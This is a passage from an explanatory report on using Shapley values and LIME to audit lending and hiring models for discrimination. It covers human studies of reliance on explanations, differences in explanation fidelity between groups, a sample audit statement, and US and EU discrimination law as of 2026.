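Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, isolated the effect of an explanation's content. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short online biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations, and all six wrong ones fitted stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

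A third of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw highlighted words explaining the predictions of one of two models, which made the same predictions for all 14 biographies. One model used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife", and the other used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The highlighting came from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered versions of the input.

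Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model as less fair and overrode more of its recommendations. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study from the McCombs School of Business, puts their override rate 4.5 percentage points above that of the group shown job-related words. But all three groups were about equally accurate, and neither kind of highlighting made participants better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

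When gendered words were highlighted, people overrode stereotypical recommendations more often, whether these were right or wrong, and the difference in error rates between men and women shrank. The difference grew when job-related words were highlighted.

A smaller difference in error rates doesn't show that people understood the model better. The recommendations labelled three of the four male teachers as professors but none of the three female teachers, a difference of 75 percentage points. Suppose someone ignored the biographies and reversed 10% of the recommendations at random. On average, they would mistake 70% of the male teachers and 10% of the female teachers for professors. The difference would fall to 60 points, and overall accuracy from 57% to 56%.

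The participants who saw job-related words are more worrying for an auditor. They received the same stereotyped recommendations as everyone else, and the innocent-looking explanation made them more likely to follow them. A chart of Model B with bars for salary and postcode could have the same effect.

### Other styles of explanation, and feelings of fairness

An early study suggests that the format matters too. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed more than 160 online workers predictions of reoffending from a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, with race as an input. They compared four styles of explanation, which described:

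- how much each input influences predictions
- statistics for the demographic groups to which the person belongs
- which changes to the person's record would change the prediction
- how similar cases turned out

Some workers judged a model trained on the raw data, and others judged one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration moved the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. The study also examined the treatment of individual defendants, some of whose predictions changed when only their recorded race changed. Dodge and colleagues found that the two explanation styles focused on a particular case were better at revealing unequal treatment of individuals, while the two that describe the whole model made people more confident that they understood it and more inclined to consider it fair. People's earlier views about machine learning and about using race as an input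 also affected their judgements.

Statements about changes to a record are easy to understand, but they would not have helped with Model B. The statement "Changing this applicant's race would not change her interest rate" is true of every applicant, and it would reassure readers even more than a chart with no bar for race.

Feeling that a decision is fair is different from being able to recognise an unfair one. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) presented 267 participants with a loan approval scenario. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both feelings contributed to the impression that the decision was fair overall. Human oversight had no detectable effect. A lender with an unfair model would benefit from these effects in the same way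 as a lender with a fair one. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the system could produce about as much trust as real ones.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Many researchers have nevertheless claimed that explanations make decisions fairer. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, searched for such claims in work published between 2016 and September 2022. They started with 1,003 records, ended up with 175 papers and sorted the claims into seven types. The table shows how many works they list as supporting and criticising each claim, along with an objection from the survey. A work can appear under several claims and in both counts.

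| Explanations are said to … | Supporting | Critical | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | 17 | 2 | Many authors don't specify which kind of fairness, or how |
| let people report on formal measures of fairness | 61 | 10 | A low attribution for a sensitive attribute doesn't guarantee equal outcomes |
| let people find the sources of unfairness | 44 | 2 | The answer depends on unstated assumptions about what is unfair |
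| let people reduce unfairness | 39 | 2 | Suppressing the sensitive attribute leaves proxies and can make bias worse |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | 48 | 39 | Explanations can mislead, by accident or on purpose |
| make people feel that a system is fair | 22 | 7 | People may feel this about an unfair system |
| let people apply their own ideas of fairness | 21 | 2 | There is little evidence that people can do so in practice |

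The most popular claim is also the most important one for Shapley audits. Model B is a counterexample, because race has an attribution of zero but the two groups pay different rates.

Experiments give some support to the claim about feelings, but mainly for feeling informed. Results on whether people consider the procedure or the outcome fair are mostly inconclusive. Deck and colleagues also question the value of raising perceived fairness for its own sake. They would prefer that people see a system as fair only when it is.

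Only 29 of the 175 papers studied human subjects. Most of the others evaluated algorithms on data or made conceptual arguments. As a result, many claims about what explanations do for people came from work that had not tested those claims on people.

Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews, who found that companies also have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal an unfair decision. A lender could do this with Model B by publishing the chart of mean absolute attributions, even though the chart contains no errors.

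### Where explanations do help

Explanations are easiest to justify when the reader can check them. In the simulated credit data, splitting the gap among the model's inputs pointed to women's reported income. A developer who sees this can compare the income records with payslips, correct them, rerun the model and see whether the gap closes. If the attribution was misleading, she has lost only a few hours. A judge or a rejected applicant usually cannot run such a check.

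*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) is much more optimistic than Deck and colleagues, concluding that explanation methods strongly support fairness. It cites a study of models that predicted reoffending among juveniles. The researchers used LIME and found that the models relied largely on static variables, meaning fixed facts about a person, wherever these were available. A developer can respond to such a finding by retraining the model without those inputs.

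The experiment with loan applicants also supports limited use of the chart. The chart helped people recognise bias when it included gender, and people who knew about the proxy used that knowledge better with a chart than without one.

People who use a model's help for everyday decisions rely on it appropriately if they follow its correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations based on the importance of inputs rarely lead people to do this, and that many studies found they made reliance less appropriate. Schoeffer and colleagues mention an exception, a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations made people much better at detecting deception.

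Standard software does little to guide developers towards the right question. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, assessed four explanation tools, including LIME, on the COMPAS data. All four identified influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of attributes the user had marked as sensitive. Alikhademi and colleagues warn that users could easily overlook proxies in charts of influential inputs. They did not assess SHAP, but its usual ranking chart has the same weakness, so the auditor has to calculate each input's share of the gap and add it to the chart herself.

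### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

An explanation can also describe the model more accurately for one group than for another. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity, which is how closely a simplified explanation reproduces the model's own predictions. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets and explained them with four methods. The table shows the average difference in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points of predictions reproduced correctly:

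| Dataset and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law school data, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Deaths in intensive care, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

In the law school data, the neural network's explanations for the worst-served racial group were 21.4 points less faithful than the average. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. A more robust way of training LIME reduced the differences for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them.

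SHAP showed no such differences when Balagopalan and colleagues used all the inputs, because a person's attributions always add up to the model's output. Differences appeared when they kept only some of the inputs, as people often do to make a chart readable. For Model B, if the auditor keeps only the input with the largest mean absolute attribution, the chart shows salary alone. The explanation is then base − x₁, which has no gap between the races, so dropping the postcode hides the model's entire 0.72-point gap. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap in the explanation differs from the gap in the model by the difference between the groups' average explanation errors. An auditor who shortens a chart should therefore add one bar for the combined attribution of the omitted inputs.

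To estimate the consequences, they simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. The larger the difference in fidelity between men and women, the larger the difference in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimated that over 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year would get a wrong decision because of the fidelity gap. The simulation borrows its assumptions about human behaviour from experiments on a different task, so this figure is only rough. Popoola and Sheppard argue that earlier surveys neglected the problem because they treated explanations as a way to diagnose bias and never as a source of it.

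### An audit statement for Model B

Deck and colleagues ask anyone making claims about explanations and fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method serves it and who benefits. A one-page audit statement can cover most of this. The experiments suggest that it should begin with the gap between groups, state which inputs are associated with the sensitive attribute, and explain any Shapley value of zero where it appears. The auditor can then test the statement on a few readers who haven't seen the analysis. If they can't say which group fares worse and through which input, she should rewrite it.

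The statement below assumes that the auditor sampled 400 white and 400 non-white applicants, who reported their own race, and that the sample averages matched the true ones. Any disclosures the law requires would be additional.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Main finding | Model B charges non-white applicants 0.72 percentage points more than white applicants on average. The postcode score accounts for the whole gap. |
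| Question | Does this version of the model use race to set interest rates, either directly or through other inputs? |
| Direct use | No. Race is not an input, so its attribution is zero. This does not mean that the two groups pay the same. |
| Value function | Interventional. We filled in missing inputs from other applicants' records and ignored correlations between inputs. We explained the interest rate itself, in percentage points. |
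| Background sample | The same 800 applicants, whom we drew at random within each group from the lender's full list of applications. We used one background sample for both groups. |
| Total gap | 0.72 points (95% confidence interval: 0.57 to 0.87). |
| Attribution by input | Postcode: 0.72 points (0.65 to 0.79). Salary: 0 points (−0.14 to 0.14). The model has no other inputs. |
| Link to race | The postcode score has a correlation of 0.6 with race. It averages 0.6 for white applicants and −0.6 for non-white applicants. |
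| Uncertainty | The intervals reflect the choice of applicants. They do not cover errors in reported race or changes that retraining might cause. |
| Not tested | Whether the postcode would still help to predict the lender's past rates if race were known, which requires the training data. Whether those past rates were fair. Whether staff change the model's rates. Other sensitive attributes, and later versions of the model. |

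## What a finding shows in fairness debates and in law

According to the audit statement for Model B, the model never uses race, and non-white applicants pay 0.72 points more because of their postcodes. People who accept both findings can still disagree about whether the lender is doing anything wrong. Some think a lender is fair as long as race plays no part in its decisions, while others think it unfair for one group to pay more, whatever the cause. Discrimination law contains versions of both ideas, so the legal significance of an attribution depends on which rule applies.

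### Equal treatment, equal opportunity and equal outcomes

Mougan and colleagues trace the idea of equal treatment to the philosopher Robert Nozick and the economist Milton Friedman, and the idea of equal opportunity to egalitarian philosophers such as John Rawls.

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution of wealth is just if people acquired and exchanged their property fairly, however unequal the result. In his best-known example, a million people each willingly pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up far richer than anyone else. Nozick thinks this wrongs nobody, because every step was fair. Someone who judges a lender by this standard will ask how it calculated the interest rates and care little about the gap in rates. For that person, attributions are the right kind of evidence, because they describe the calculation.

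Neither Nozick nor Friedman offers much support for discrimination audits, though. Nozick's theory would let private lenders choose their customers for almost any reason, and Friedman opposed laws against discrimination by private employers. Milton and Rose Friedman did write in *Free to Choose* (1980) that people's opportunities should depend on their abilities, not on their colour or sex, but they called this equality of opportunity.

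In machine learning, "equality of opportunity" is the part of equalised odds that requires borrowers who would repay to have the same chance of approval in both groups. A lender can meet this standard even if fewer women than men would repay. Rawls meant something more demanding by the phrase. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. He would also want to know why fewer women would repay. If employers pay women less for the same work, women and men already have unequal prospects before they apply for a loan.

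Attributions can help on this view too. The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, whom Mougan and colleagues also cite, argued in 1989 that inequality is unjust when it results from bad luck rather than people's own choices. Suppose women's credit scores are 5 points lower on average, and an auditor traces 3 points to late payments and 2 to parents' income. People don't choose their parents, so Arneson and Cohen would object to at least those 2 points. They might also object to the other 3 if women pay late because their employers give them irregular hours, but the auditor can't learn that from the attributions.

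People who want equal outcomes look first at the demographic parity gap. Mougan and colleagues object that closing the gap may require a model to prefer members of one group to people with better prospects in the other. A defender of equal outcomes can answer that past discrimination helped produce the difference in prospects. Mougan and colleagues leave the choice of fairness ideal to social scientists and the public.

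The table applies three of these standards to lenders from earlier examples:

| Lender | Race alone never changes the rate | Attributions have the same distribution in both groups | Average rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model B, with rates adjusted by race to close the gap | no | no | yes |
| Salary only, with salaries that differ by race | yes | no | no |

Model B and the salary-only lender get the same results, but many people would judge them differently. Salary affects a person's ability to repay, whereas Model B uses the postcode only because it reveals race. So disagreements about fairness are often about which inputs are legitimate.

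### Which inputs are justified

An attribution measures an input's effect, but justifying the use of that input requires other evidence. For example, the US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. A Shapley audit of this rule would have attributed part of the racial gap in hiring to the diploma, and the company could have accepted that result while still defending the requirement.

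The company lost because it had not shown that its requirements were related to performance in the jobs, a defence called business necessity. Employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were doing the work well. If they had been making dangerous mistakes, the company might have won, even though the diploma's attribution would have been the same. A lender making a similar defence of its use of postcodes would need to show that postcodes predict repayment among applicants of the same race, and that it could not predict it nearly as well without them.

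The Berkeley admissions case is harder. In 1973, the university's graduate programmes admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found a slight advantage for women after accounting for women's preference for the more competitive departments. In a model of these decisions, the applicant's department would therefore account for the whole 9-point gap.

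Someone who wants to know whether the admissions committees discriminated can reasonably treat department as a legitimate input. But someone using the same attribution to judge whether the university offers women equal access may not accept department as an excuse. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell also pointed out that girls' upbringing and schooling had steered them away from some fields. And the university decides how many places each department has. If it moved places from engineering to English, the gap would shrink without any committee judging applicants differently.

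Legislators and courts have settled some of these questions, sometimes differently. California and Massachusetts ban insurers from using credit scores to price car insurance, but most US states allow it. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even if accurate statistics supported the difference.

Where no law settles which proxies are acceptable, the company usually decides. An auditor has no special authority to overrule that decision, but she can report who approved an input, on what evidence, and whether anyone consulted the people it disadvantages.

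### Can race or sex be separated from everything else?

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that it is often not meaningful to ask what would happen if sex changed and everything else stayed fixed, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a particular society. Many methods treat sex as a single variable that influences others, such as the department to which someone applies, and the analyst then asks this question.

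Moving diagonally is what makes a chess piece a bishop, not an effect of being one, so nobody can find the effect of "being a bishop" by turning the piece into a rook and letting it keep its diagonal moves. Similarly, part of being a woman in 1973 was growing up with certain expectations about which subjects to study. We therefore cannot learn how the university treated women by considering an applicant who has a man's upbringing, interests and department but is recorded as a woman.

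The objection also applies to race in the loan example. In a city with a history of redlining, being kept out of certain neighbourhoods by lenders and landlords was arguably part of being Black. If so, the interventional attribution of race in Model B is zero because the method has separated race from something that is part of it. Causal Shapley values have the same problem, because they require the auditor to decide whether race influences postcode or shares a cause with it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would question both options. They conclude that we need a view of what the category of sex is, and of what people owe each other because of it, before we know what to measure, so we can't first measure the causal effect of sex and then decide whether it is unfair.

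Auditors have several replies. The simplest is that a test for direct use concerns the numbers entered into a model, which Janzing and colleagues distinguish from a person's characteristics. Changing the entry for race in Model A changes the interest rate, and an auditor needs no theory of race to see that. But because the test concerns only the entry, auditors can learn very little from an attribution of zero about how the lender treats Black people.

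She can also change several related inputs together, as the journalists did with the language inputs in Rotterdam's fraud model, or treat them as one player. If race and postcode form a single player in Model B, that player receives the whole gap. She then has to decide which inputs belong with race, including whether salary does, given the history of discrimination at work. Her answer will depend on what she thinks race is, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue.

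For decisions based on names or photographs, Greiner and Rubin (2011) suggest studying the effect of perceived race instead of race itself, because an experimenter can change the name on a CV but not the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) replies that the name affects the reader because of everything the reader associates with being Black, so the experiment does not isolate a simple trait. That seems right, but the result is no less useful. If a hiring model gives a lower score to the same CV with a different name, the employer has a problem whichever theory of race is correct.

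The objection applies less to the gap and its division among the inputs, because these come from comparing applicants as they are, without imagining anyone as a different race. They still can't show whether the difference is wrong, so people have to argue about that openly.

### Discrimination law in the United States

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification.

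The main lending statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. Under *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB's amendment to that regulation, a credit scoring system may use age but no other protected characteristic. Model A would therefore be unlawful, and an auditor could prove it by changing only the recorded race. The version of Model B that adjusts rates by race to close the gap would be unlawful for the same reason.

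The rule on age shows how closely a measurement has to match the law. Regulation B forbids lenders to treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group that they favour most. Suppose a scorecard awards these points:

| Age | Share of applicants | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 30% | 0 |
| 30 to 61 | 60% | 20 |
| 62 or over | 10% | 15 |

The scorecard breaks the rule because it gives older applicants fewer points for age (15) than applicants aged 30 to 61 (20). With all applicants as the background sample, the average is 13.5 points, so an older applicant's age has an attribution of +1.5, which looks like a bonus. To detect the violation, the auditor has to use applicants aged 30 to 61 as the background sample, which gives an attribution of −5.

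A disparate-impact case usually has three steps, and each needs different evidence:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The gap and each input's share of it are relevant here.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. An input's contribution to accuracy can help, if the data on outcomes are reliable.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the need. This requires models retrained without the input.

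In employment cases, the claimant must identify the specific practice that causes the disparity, unless the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis. A lawyer might argue that this exception covers collinear inputs such as income and postcode in Models C and D, where we can't tell from the data which input causes the disparity.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Its amended Regulation B took effect on 21 July. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others,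 won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August.

Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977, but the new version states that ECOA does not provide for one. A neutral criterion is now unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. For Model B, the lender would have had to justify its use of postcodes under the old test, whereas now someone has to show that the lender used them in order to charge non-white people more.

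Attributions can't establish that. Nobody at the lender chose the postcode's weight, which came from fitting the model to the clerks' rates. Even a lender that reads the audit and keeps the model may not have the required intention. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men. The Court held that awareness of the effect on women was not enough, and that legislators must have acted at least partly because of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but if courts read the new rule the same way, proof that a model uses a proxy will rarely be enough. An auditor could contribute more by finding out how the lender chose its inputs, for example whether it added the postcode after its lawyers told it to remove race.

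The CFPB bases its change on the text of ECOA, which, unlike some other civil rights laws, contains no language about the effects of a practice. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account when designing their policies. Many opponents replied that Congress did intend an effects test. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents also argued that the test matters more now that lenders use complex AI systems. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it.

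The courts will probably settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact, since the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that a suit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, and Rouzer (2026) describes the case on behalf of NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

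Disparate impact claims are also still possible outside ECOA. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims. Private claimants can still sue under both laws, whatever the agencies do. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that its model penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their colleges. An auditor with access to the model could have directly measured how much that input contributed to the gap between groups.

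### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has similar categories but separates them differently. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds such as ethnic origin or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Neither requires an intention to discriminate. A company generally can't justify direct discrimination by showing a legitimate aim, apart from narrow exceptions. Whether the lender can use that defence for Model B therefore depends largely on which category the model falls into.

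Most lawyers would probably classify Model B as indirect discrimination, because it applies the same formula to everyone. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that lawyers are too quick to classify algorithms as indirectly discriminatory, and that using proxies is sometimes direct discrimination.

A criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic can amount to direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, even though the council had meant only to help pensioners. Similarly, a model that rejects everyone with the title Ms may discriminate directly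 even if it ignores the gender column.

It is harder to say how closely an input must correspond to a protected characteristic to count as that characteristic. The postcode in the loan example is not an exact proxy for race, but a model can combine many weak proxies into a strong one. In the Adult data, for example, the other inputs together are a strong proxy for gender. No statute specifies an AUC above which an input, or a combination of inputs, counts as the characteristic.

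Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth also consider decisions influenced by conscious or unconscious prejudice, which a model trained on those decisions can reproduce. On this argument, Model B's history matters, and the regressions on the clerks' past rates become strong evidence because they trace the penalty on postcodes to the clerks' penalty on race.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, but at normal height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian authorities to decide whether it had. The complainant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma herself, but the Court ruled that she could still rely on the law because she suffered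 the same disadvantage as her neighbours. By the same reasoning, a white applicant who pays more under Model B because she lives in a mostly non-white area might have a claim.

The table matches each legal category to the measurements in an audit:

| Category | Relevant measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Change in output when only the recorded attribute changes; for a proxy, its attribution and its link to the attribute | Whether anyone chose the proxy in order to disadvantage a group |
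| Disparate impact (US) | Gap between groups and each input's share of it | Whether the business needs the input, and whether a fairer alternative exists |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Change in output when only the recorded attribute changes; for a proxy, how exactly it reveals the attribute | How exact a proxy has to be, and why the company uses it |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Gap between groups and each input's share of it | Whether the aim is legitimate and the input necessary |

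### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders may also use Shapley values to explain individual refusals. US law entitles a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision, and the 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change that requirement.

The official commentary on Regulation B does not prescribe a method, but it gives two examples for credit scoring systems. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants at or just above the pass mark. It can also use any method with substantially similar results. In a scorecard that simply adds up points, both examples amount to ranking interventional Shapley values, with different background samples. The choice can change the reason:

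| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, at or just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls 15 points short on income and 7 on time in her job, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who barely passed, she falls 4 points short on income and 8 on time in her job. Either reason would satisfy the commentary. (Retraining the model can also change the reason.)

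The commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. This is an argument against conditional Shapley values, which can give an attribution to an input the model ignores. But even a correct reason doesn't show how groups compare. A rejected applicant who learns that her neighbourhood counted against her can't tell from the notice that non-white applicants fare worse on average.

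In the European Union, the most important recent ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The Court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

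The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Changing an input and rerunning the model comes closer to providing this than a list of Shapley values does. She can't work out from an attribution of −20 for income what income would have been sufficient. As with the American notices, the customer has a right to an explanation of her own result, not to a comparison between groups.

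### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Many hiring systems are also on the list, which is Annex III of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of the relevant provisions:

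| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4a | Lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias | Summer 2026 |
| Article 10 | Requires providers to examine their training and test data for bias and take steps to reduce it | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 13 | Requires providers to give the organisations that use a system the information they need to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
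| Article 86 | Entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with the uncertainty described below |

Article 4a may matter most to auditors, since they often lack data on race. It replaces a narrower permission that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Organisations can rely on it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also must not let other parties access the data, which could be a serious obstacle for an outside auditor. She might have to write the code and let the lender run it, which would make it harder to keep the audit independent. The article expressly places no duty to look for bias on organisations other than providers of high-risk systems.

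It is unclear how far Article 86 applies for now. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date was still 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The Act also exempts most systems already in use before then, unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring their existing high-risk systems into line by August 2030. A rejected borrower may therefore get little from Article 86 for now, but she can still rely on data protection law, as the Austrian customer did.

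None of these laws and rulings mentions Shapley values or requires any particular method of explanation. A company may use Shapley values if they provide the information the law requires, but using them does not by itself establish compliance. The technical standards that accompany the AI Act could be more specific, and companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared so far.
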